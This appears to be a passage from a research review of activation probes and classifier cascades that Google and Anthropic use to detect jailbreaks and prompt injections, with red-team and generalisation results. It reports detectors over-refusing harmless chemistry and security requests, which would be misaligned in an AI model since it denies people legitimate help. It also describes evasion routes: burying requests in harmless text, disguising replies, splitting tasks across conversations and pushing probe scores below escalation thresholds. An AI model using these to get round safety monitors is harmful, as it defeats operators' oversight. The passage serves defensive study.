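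AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and found designs similar to MultiMax without being given them. Its best probe had an overall error of 2.53%. The team presents this probe and the selected one as ways to avoid training on long prompts, though this is less clear for AlphaEvolve's probe because the search used some long prompts to score candidates. When the researchers simulated repeatedly training 100 versions and picking the best, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's 51% of the time, so neither is clearly better. Both beat the averaged linear probe every time.

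The rolling windows help with one difference between training and use. On public text-classification tasks with similar training and test data, the plain attention probe did about as well as any other design.

### A cascade of a probe and a language model

A cascade uses the cheap detector for clear cases and the expensive one for doubtful cases. Here the probe's score $f$ decides which requests Gemini 2.5 Flash has to check:

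$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask Flash} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{attack} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

The two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, set the balance between cost and error. The method for choosing them starts with a hypothetical setup in which Flash handles every request, then hands requests over to the probe, beginning with the lowest and highest scores. Each handover saves a call to Flash and may add an error, or remove one if the probe is right about a request that Flash would get wrong. At every step, the method extends the probe's range at the low or high end, whichever adds less error per call saved.

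The cascade had its lowest error when it sent about 8% of requests to Flash, and that error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. Sending only those requests would cut the cost of Flash to about a twelfth if they were of average length. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can do better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. That figure probably refers to a cascade that sends fewer requests to Flash and has a slightly higher error than the best one. An appendix gives the share sent to Flash by the best cascade as about 3% rather than 8%, so the exact saving is uncertain.

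The cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models, so any cascade that sends few requests to Flash will be cheap. But most of the points on the team's cost curve have wide, overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The curve also shows the results of many thresholds on the test data itself, which tends to make the best point look better than it is. The team considers this a minor problem because it varied only one parameter.

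The error bars also measure different things for the two detectors. For the probe, they show how much the result might change if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best. For Flash, they show the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. The cascade's error bars combine the two, and most of the uncertainty comes from the probe.

A cascade can't correct every mistake the probe makes, because it sends only the doubtful cases to Flash. If the probe scores an attack below $\tau_1$, the cascade allows it without running Flash, so an attacker who can reliably push the score that low would bypass Flash.

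### Attackers who adapt

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite research arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and may be impossible. Their own red-teaming set was a fairly weak test because the attacker had only one attempt per request.

The team first tried a more elaborate automated attacker, which made up to ten attempts and was given feedback after each one on whether it had evaded the detector and obtained a harmful answer. This worked no better than starting afresh each time. That is only weak evidence that feedback doesn't help attackers. Adapting did help the attackers in Google DeepMind's prompt injection tests, so this one may just have been bad at using feedback.

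After AlphaEvolve improved the attacker's instructions, a single attempt succeeded 26% of the time, up from 20%. By the same rough calculation as for Gray Swan's tracker, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 95% of the time, so an operator would need to notice users who keep trying. The team recommends combining detectors with account-level measures.

The study also tests the probes only on what users send, not on Gemini's replies as it writes them. That could matter for disguised requests, because the reply may be easier to recognise as harmful than the request. The probes also read only one layer of the model, and the team suggests that reading every layer, as Anthropic has done, might improve them.

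### What Google has deployed since

The study informed the probes that Google put into Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues don't specify which design Google uses, what its threshold is or what happens when it flags a request. They also don't report error rates from live traffic. The test results are therefore only a rough guide to how the deployed probes perform.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in one set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. This reached an alert threshold, which warns that a model may be approaching the level at which Google thinks it could add to severe harm. Google judged that the model hadn't reached that level but kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

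Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released widely in October 2026, has three layers of protection against jailbreaks, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. The first analyses the request and the conversation around it. The second uses internal components to detect harmful inputs that look harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can interrupt a conversation. The second layer sounds like activation probes, but the article doesn't use that term, and its description would also fit other detectors that work inside the model.

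Google combines defences against prompt injection in a similar way. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes text classifiers that scan web pages and emails before they reach the part of the agent that plans its actions, followed by "model-level checks" as Gemini reads them. Fixed rules outside the model then restrict which links Gemini can open, because Google accepts that no detector catches every injection.

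*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, provides some independent evidence about Gemini's safeguards as a whole. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were the cheapest to jailbreak, and costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. The test covers each model together with its safeguards, so it can't show whether a probe failed, whether one was active or how much worse Gemini would have done without it. The results suggest that having probes in production hadn't made Gemini hard to jailbreak by July 2026.

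For Argon, Google also avoids part of the sorting problem by giving selected security teams a version without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind Program, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). These teams can ask about software weaknesses without a detector having to classify their intent from the wording. Everyone else uses the guarded version, where a student's question and an attacker's can still look the same to the detector.

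## Anthropic's combination of a probe and an outside classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Like Google's cascade, it runs a probe first. Google's cascade uses a language model's verdict when the probe's score is inconclusive, while Anthropic's system averages the probe's score with that of an outside text classifier, also a language model, when a conversation looks suspicious. The system uses less than 4% of the computing power of Anthropic's earlier text-only design. It also did better against human attackers, though so few attacks succeeded that the size of the improvement is uncertain.

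### Judging a reply together with its prompt

The earlier design had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is harmful and what is allowed. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled toxic chemicals. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

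Anthropic reports that these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on many forbidden questions. In one Anthropic test, 183 outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a prototype to give detailed answers to all ten questions on a list. Participants in a bounty programme, which paid for successful attacks, found one universal jailbreak of the first-generation system.

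Later testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attackers hid a harmful request among harmless material, and the prompt classifier missed it. Others got the model to disguise its reply, and the reply classifier couldn't always recognise the content without the prompt.

The homework helper shows why a checker should read the request and the reply together. A request for a story about a maths lesson is harmless on its own, and so is a reply that ends "and the teacher wrote 7 on the board". A checker that reads both, along with the worksheet the pupil pasted in, can detect that the story gives away the answer to question 4.

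Disguising a request or reply can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two such attacks on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A jailbroken answer may therefore be wrong, but the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

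The team replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the prompt first, then judges the growing reply in batches, taking the prompt into account each time. It reuses stored computations on the earlier text instead of processing that text again with each batch. The team didn't need to train it specially, because the existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole conversations.

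To compare the two designs, Anthropic offered red-teamers up to tens of thousands of dollars for getting past them. The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Other language models judged the detail using a list of points for each question. Anthropic set the thresholds so that both designs refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so neither could look safer just by refusing more.

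Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. With four of the 13, attackers got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimate. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing, because a larger model now had to read the replies as well as the prompts.

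### A probe that scores every token

The team first reduced this computational overhead by putting a smaller text classifier in front of the larger one. They later replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

A probe that watches a reply in progress has to give a score after every token, without knowing how the reply will end. Anthropic's version joins the activations from all $L$ layers into one long list, $h_t = [h_{1,t};\, \dots;\, h_{L,t}]$, and computes

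$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b.$$

Google's probes read only one layer. In Anthropic's tests, a probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and every version with fewer layers did worse.

During training, the team averages each score with the 15 before it:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

This has the same purpose as the rolling windows in Google's probes. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer ones made the probe worse.

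In use, the probe replaces the window with a running average in which old scores gradually fade:

$$s_t = \beta s_{t-1} + (1-\beta) z_t,$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The computer then has to remember only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

### Two conversations with the same opening

The probe scores every token, but the training labels apply to whole conversations, so harmless tokens can be labelled "harmful". For example, two conversations might begin with the same request for help with a chemistry essay. If one stays harmless and the other turns into a request for help with a weapon, the second conversation's "harmful" label also covers its essay request.

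Both openings produce identical activations, but one is labeled harmful and the other harmless. If every token counts equally, the best the probe can do is assign the opening a 50% chance of being harmful, which is a poor estimate for a request about an essay.

Anthropic's loss function gives more weight to the tokens that look most harmful to the probe:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t a_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

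Here $y$ is the conversation's label, and $\ell$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to that label. (The full formula has an extra setting that sharpens or flattens the weights, which the team left at 1.)

For example, suppose each conversation has two scores, one for the opening and one for the ending. The probe already scores the endings well, giving 4 to the harmful one and −4 to the harmless one. The table shows the total loss over both conversations for two possible estimates of the shared opening.

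| Estimated chance that the opening is harmful | Total loss with equal weights | Total loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2% | 2.04 | 0.04 |

With equal weights, the probe does better by giving the opening a 50% chance of being harmful, but with Anthropic's weights, it does better by treating the opening as harmless. This is because Anthropic's weights put over 99.9% of the weight on the ending of the harmful conversation, so the probe is penalized very little for its low estimate of the opening.

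The same weighting penalizes false alarms. If a harmless conversation has 99 scores of −4 and one score of 4, that one mistake gets about 97% of the weight. This suits a live system, where one flag is enough to block the rest of a reply.

When the team trained probes without the smoothing, the weighting or both, the probe with neither let through the most attacks. Smoothing and weighting each helped alone, and using both worked best. A simpler method, which judged the whole conversation by the highest score so far, also did worse than the combination. Training with that method adjusts the probe using only one token at a time.

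The team trained the probe on about a quarter of the available conversations, and more data didn't improve it. Unlike Google's team, Anthropic's team recomputed the activations during training instead of saving them, because moving the large saved files took longer than calculating the activations again.

### What the probe costs

For each token, a linear probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per activation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each:

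$$2 \times 46 \times 4096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token.}$$

A separate text classifier has to run a whole language model, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. The example uses sizes from Google's open-weight Gemma family, since Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's, but the gap is so large that other sizes wouldn't change the conclusion.

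The saving for the whole system is much smaller, because some conversations still go to the text classifier. Let $C$ be the cost of running the larger classifier on all traffic. The smaller classifier cost about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic, while the probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5%. If the escalated conversations are of average length, the costs are

$$\tfrac{1}{3}C + 0.10\,C \approx 0.43\,C \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.055\,C.$$

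The difference is about eightfold, which matches the saving the team reports. More than three-quarters of the older cascade's compute went to running the smaller classifier on everything, and the probe removes almost all of that.

The paper also mentions a hundredfold saving from using a cascade instead of running the larger classifier on every conversation, but this figure comes from a test collection, not live traffic. At the 5.5% escalation rate seen in production, the equivalent saving is about eighteenfold.

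### Evidence that the two detectors make different mistakes

A second detector adds little if it fails on the same attacks as the first. To check for this overlap, the team used about 7,000 past red-team conversations, written by people whose attacks were never in the training data. It compared three detectors, each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations: a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and the larger and smaller text classifiers from the older cascade.

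On its own, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger one. The team also measured how similarly each pair of detectors ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. It was lower between the probe and the larger classifier than between the two text classifiers.

The probe and the larger classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe therefore seems to detect something useful that the text classifiers miss. Noise in one detector's scores could also produce a low correlation, but averaging in noise wouldn't be expected to catch more attacks.

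The team chose the weights for each pair that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test data, so every combination looks somewhat better than it would on new attacks. This bias is probably small for the pairing of the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

The experiment can't show whether the probe's advantage comes from reading activations or from model size, because the probe uses the internal state of a large model and the text classifiers are smaller models. A text classifier as large as Claude Sonnet 4 might also have caught attacks that the smaller ones missed. An operator may not care about the reason, since running such a classifier on all traffic would be very expensive, while the probe uses activations that the model already computes.

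The test was also easier than live use in two ways. The attacks already existed, so nobody had adapted them to this probe, and Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if a detector flagged it at any point, even near the end of a harmful reply. They acknowledge that this counting rule may understate the attack success rate.

All the detectors refused the same share of WildChat conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others did. A detector that rarely refuses everyday chat can therefore still refuse chemistry students much more often. This resembles the problem with harmless security questions in Google's tests, and it is a good reason not to let the probe refuse requests on its own.

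### The production system

The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe scores every conversation as the reply is written, and when the score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If a student's harmless question gets 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier, the final score is −0.7. A system that refuses anything above 0 would answer the question, but a higher score from the probe could still lead it to refuse.

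Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records a detector's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, and it may be lower because some of those refusals may have been of real attacks.

Red-teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. The table compares the system with the three earlier ones. Compute use is relative to Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

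| System | Protected model | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

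Anthropic puts the system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. Anthropic describes the new rate as 87% lower than the original 0.38%, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% of traffic refused by Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The measurement periods also differ, since the figures for the earlier systems come from their first week in use.

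The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last three systems. If the final system were no better than the cascade before it, red-teamers would find about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none almost half the time. This assumes, as a simplification, that every query has the same independent chance of success. The evidence that exchange classifiers in general improve on the older design is stronger. The three systems that used them had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design.

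Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that answers all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Early in the paper, they define the term more loosely, as a jailbreak that works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight, so it would qualify under that definition.

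### Limits of the red-team comparison

The four tests differed. For each of the last two systems, four of the eight questions were new, and attackers received sample questions with the grading criteria and could earn up to $35,000. These changes probably made the later tests harder to withstand. The protected models also changed, and a newer model may refuse more by itself or give a more detailed answer once jailbroken. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change of model matters much when comparing the first two systems, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

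Bounty hunters also aren't the strongest possible attackers. None of them found an attack on the text-only cascade that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system passed the same kind of bounty test, but that doesn't show it would withstand such experts. Anthropic has also said that government testers from the United States and Britain found a universal jailbreak of earlier safeguards, which led it to redesign them.

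All the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the tests cover only one kind of harm. Outside reviewers assessed *Constitutional Classifiers++* before it appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but reviewers don't normally rerun tests of this kind.

Anthropic also argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. The paper doesn't test this separately, since the red-teamers attacked only the combined probe and classifier.

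### Use against cyberattacks in 2026

Anthropic has since applied the design to cyber misuse. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, the classifiers on that model read both activations and text, which Anthropic's shorter description of them did not specify. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic, a separate language model checks what the probe flags, and the final decision combines both results. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user who triggers a false alarm can still get an answer.

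In the June tests, one outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and none got a harmful answer to any cyber request. Within a few hours, red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a new jailbreak that did get such answers. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks. The institute's findings were interim, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

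A public bounty programme received about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each limited to one task. The participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. They couldn't automate their attacks heavily or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as the UK institute's testers or a well-equipped criminal might. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back and try again, completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards.

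Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same two stages with one change in wording. In the June description, the probe escalated traffic that looked suspicious, and in the September one it escalates anything related to cybersecurity. If the new wording reflects a real change, the probe now acts more like a topic filter, as the first stage of OpenAI's biology safeguards for GPT-5 did, and leaves more of the judgement to the classifier.

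Outside testers again found no universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 over about 74 hours without getting a working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, the testers divided a task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow and used a weaker second model to help finish the exploit. Anthropic expects the weaker models could do about as well on their own. Even so, an exchange classifier can only connect the parts of an attack that appear in the conversation it is reading, and in one of the four sessions the testers spread some of the parts over several conversations.

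The 0.05% refusal rate doesn't apply to these cyber safeguards. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless and low-risk security requests as a safety margin, and made that margin wider than for earlier models. Fable 5.1 blocks defensive programming work less often than Fable 5 but more often than Claude Opus 5. These comparisons cover each model together with all its safeguards, so they can't show how much the probe contributes.

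A detector can also fail because it isn't running properly, or at all. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that software bugs around the classifiers could be as effective as a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a much larger lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging, so the company had to search the old transcripts with another model. That search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

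## How detectors fare on unfamiliar inputs and against attackers who adapt

A detector that is running properly can still fail on inputs unlike its training examples, as Google's averaged probe did on very long prompts. Probes that look almost perfect on familiar data have missed most or all of the harmful requests in some new datasets. Better training examples prevent many of these errors but not all. An attacker who knows about the detector is a separate problem, because they can look for inputs on which it fails.

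### Probes that failed on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested them on requests from other sources. They used seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the last-layer activations at the prompt's final token and was trained on only two public datasets, one entirely harmful and the other entirely harmless.

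Every probe was over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same two datasets. For the harder test, the probes were trained on harmless examples from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested on new datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, and Dolly, which contains only harmless ones. The table gives the range across the seven models.

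| Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught | Harmless Dolly requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

On the new data, probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful set flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly requests than of the harmful requests in either test set on four of the seven models. The probes also did worse on the larger Gemma and Llama models than on the smaller ones.

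The team suspected that the probes had learned surface features of the text instead of harmfulness. To check this, it first trained simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases. On familiar data these were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. This shows that the familiar test was easy, but it doesn't prove that the probes relied on words, because a detector that recognised harm would also score well on it.

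In the next experiment, the team had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then reworded them, the probes flagged at most 17%, so the original phrasing had caused most of the false alarms. Single words also caused false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words.

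The training data could explain much of this. If a probe is trained on only one harmful dataset and one harmless one, any difference between the two predicts the label. Because Alpaca consists largely of commands, for instance, the probe might learn to classify questions as harmful and commands as harmless. It would then miss the harmful commands in AdvBench. It could also flag a question about baking bread, because its training data included no harmless requests worded as questions.

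Wang and colleagues argue that the weakness is inherent in probing, because probes on other layers and two other types of classifier failed in similar ways. But all of them learned from the same kind of paired datasets. When the team asked the models directly whether each request was harmful, they classified at least 96.5% correctly in each of four datasets. This suggests that the models compute something useful about harm that the probes hadn't learned to read. The experiments are good evidence that a near-perfect score on familiar data can be worthless, but weaker evidence about what a probe can do with more varied training.

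### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that use the same vocabulary, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by spotting words. One pair asks how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process (a running program). In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the independent researcher Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on these prompts for four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training and compared it with classifiers that used only the text.

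On XSTest, the probes reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. The probes outperformed the text classifiers on every held-out group of prompts for all four models.

Tsatsos then tested the same kind of probes on OR-Bench, which uses prompts written by a different method. The test used 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts.

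| Detector | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Toxic OR-Bench prompts caught | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported | not reported |

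The probes' lead over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for the Llama model the two confidence intervals overlapped. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so their false alarms fell mainly on requests that merely sound dangerous. A probe like this could make a chatbot frustrating for a nurse or a security student but hardly affect other users. Some of the errors may come from OR-Bench's labels, which its own moderation process assigned.

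These probes still did much better on unfamiliar data than most of those in *False Sense of Security*, although the test sets differ. They were trained on only 450 prompts, so the variety of examples may matter more than the number.

The detection threshold also transferred poorly. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes ranked the OR-Bench prompts better than chance, but gave the toxic ones lower scores than XSTest's unsafe prompts. An operator who kept the old threshold would miss most of the toxic prompts, and might not notice without labelled examples from the new source. Misplaced thresholds may also explain some of the failures Wang and colleagues measured, but not the probes that flagged more harmless requests than harmful ones.

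A classifier that counts characters is also a weak baseline. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares probes with classifiers that use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a separate model that represent a text's meaning. All the activation monitors had an AUC of at least 0.998 on familiar data. On a test set that differed from the training data, linear probes beat a word-count classifier by 0.06 but did no better than the sentence-embedding classifiers. With 500 training examples of each class, the best activation monitor reached 0.77 and the embedding classifier 0.80.

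In that study, however, a probe with 2,000 examples of each class beat the embedding classifier by 0.11 on prompts with added framing, and it did so on all 15 models. Activations can therefore help when the presentation of a request changes. But on other inputs, an operator who can run a good text classifier may gain little from a probe apart from the lower cost.

Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after the model changes. The study applied each probe, without retraining, to two newer models built from the original, the developer's chat version and a version trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction in the activations that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

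This is better than you would expect from the Frontier Model Forum's advice that developers generally need to retrain a probe for each new version. But the false alarm rate didn't always carry over. On the models trained on another model's reasoning, the transferred probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. A developer might be able to keep the probe but would still have to check its threshold.

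### Testing with one dataset left out

The usual way to test a detector is to pool several datasets, hold back some examples from each and train on the rest, so the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, holds back a whole dataset instead. Given datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, he trains a probe on all but $D_i$, tests it on $D_i$, and repeats this for every $i$.

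He assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, plainly harmful requests and harmless text. The table shows the AUC of probes on four open-weight models under both kinds of test.

| Model | Some examples held back from each dataset | A whole dataset held back |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
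| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The usual test overstated the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165. At an AUC of 0.912, the probe ranks a random attack below a random harmless prompt about 88 times in 1,000, compared with 4 times at an AUC of 0.996.

Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of an agent's tools, but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. The Llama probe's overall false positive rate was 6.8%, but it flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and 17.4% of the harmless staff emails from Enron, an energy company.

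Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the label right just by recognising the dataset from its formatting. A simple classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the Llama model's activations 89% of the time.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a similar effect by testing whether its probes could tell apart two collections of harmless text. A probe that responded only to harm should have an AUC close to 0.5 on this test. An early-layer probe had an AUC of 0.866, higher than the 0.643 it achieved at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A middle-layer probe was much better at detecting harm, with an AUC of 0.933, but it also separated the two harmless collections with an AUC of 0.792.

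One-sided datasets don't explain the whole gap. For five datasets with a more even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, keeping the whole dataset out of training still lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on average. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training. None changed the overall result by more than 1.75 points, and the largest change was for the worse.

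That change came from removing the parts of the activations that best identified each dataset. It raised accuracy on a set of injected emails by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. The features that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a developer can't simply delete them. (Another remedy, which the paper calls adversarial training, tries to stop a second classifier from recognising the dataset. It doesn't train the detector on attacks.)

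The pooled AUC could exaggerate the gap somewhat. It compares scores from probes that were each trained with a different dataset left out, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But accuracy on individual datasets usually fell too, by 1 to 25 points in the six cases where Fomin could compare the two kinds of test directly.

The same test helps explain the results of TaskTracker, the injection detector that Abdelnabi and colleagues built. Its main test set contained new kinds of injected task, but Fomin points out that the training and test data came from the same underlying datasets. That may be why TaskTracker did worse on the harder, non-public data.

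Guard models such as Qwen3Guard also did much worse on new prompts, so unfamiliar data isn't a reason to prefer text filters in general. Fomin compared his probe with Llama Guard at similar false positive rates (3.7% and 3.0%). The probe, tested only on datasets it hadn't seen, caught 53% of indirect injections and 60% of jailbreaks, while Llama Guard caught 27% and 29%. Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests, which it was built to recognise, and the probe caught 65%.

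Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, so his comparison with other companies' products needs independent confirmation. His finding that probes look worse under a stricter test needs it less, because that result does little to help Zenity sell its products. He has released the code, so other researchers can check both.

### Better training examples and an added instruction

Developers can remove some of the misleading clues by choosing training examples more carefully. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that doing well on the standard test for injection probes hardly requires a language model. A classifier given only the texts' lengths and positions in the conversation reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

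They added two kinds of harmless examples to the training data: copies of the attack conversations with the injection removed, and harmless text formatted like an injection. For the café assistant, these might be the café's page without the line addressed to AI systems, and a page with a similar-looking line that only gives the opening hours. A probe can't separate these from an attack by position or format, so it has to learn something closer to the injection itself.

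On six open-weight models, the new examples cut the probe's false alarm rate from 41–80% to 4–27% on conversations without an injection, and from 92–98% to 3–16% on the harmless look-alikes. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probe also caught more of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, a median of 95% compared with 91% without the new examples.

These results support the objection to the paired datasets in *False Sense of Security*, because Kale and Vishwanath changed only the training data. However, the figures come from applications the probe had seen in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the detection rate depended on the model and on how the threshold was set. The same examples also improved a text-only filter, so the benefit isn't specific to activations.

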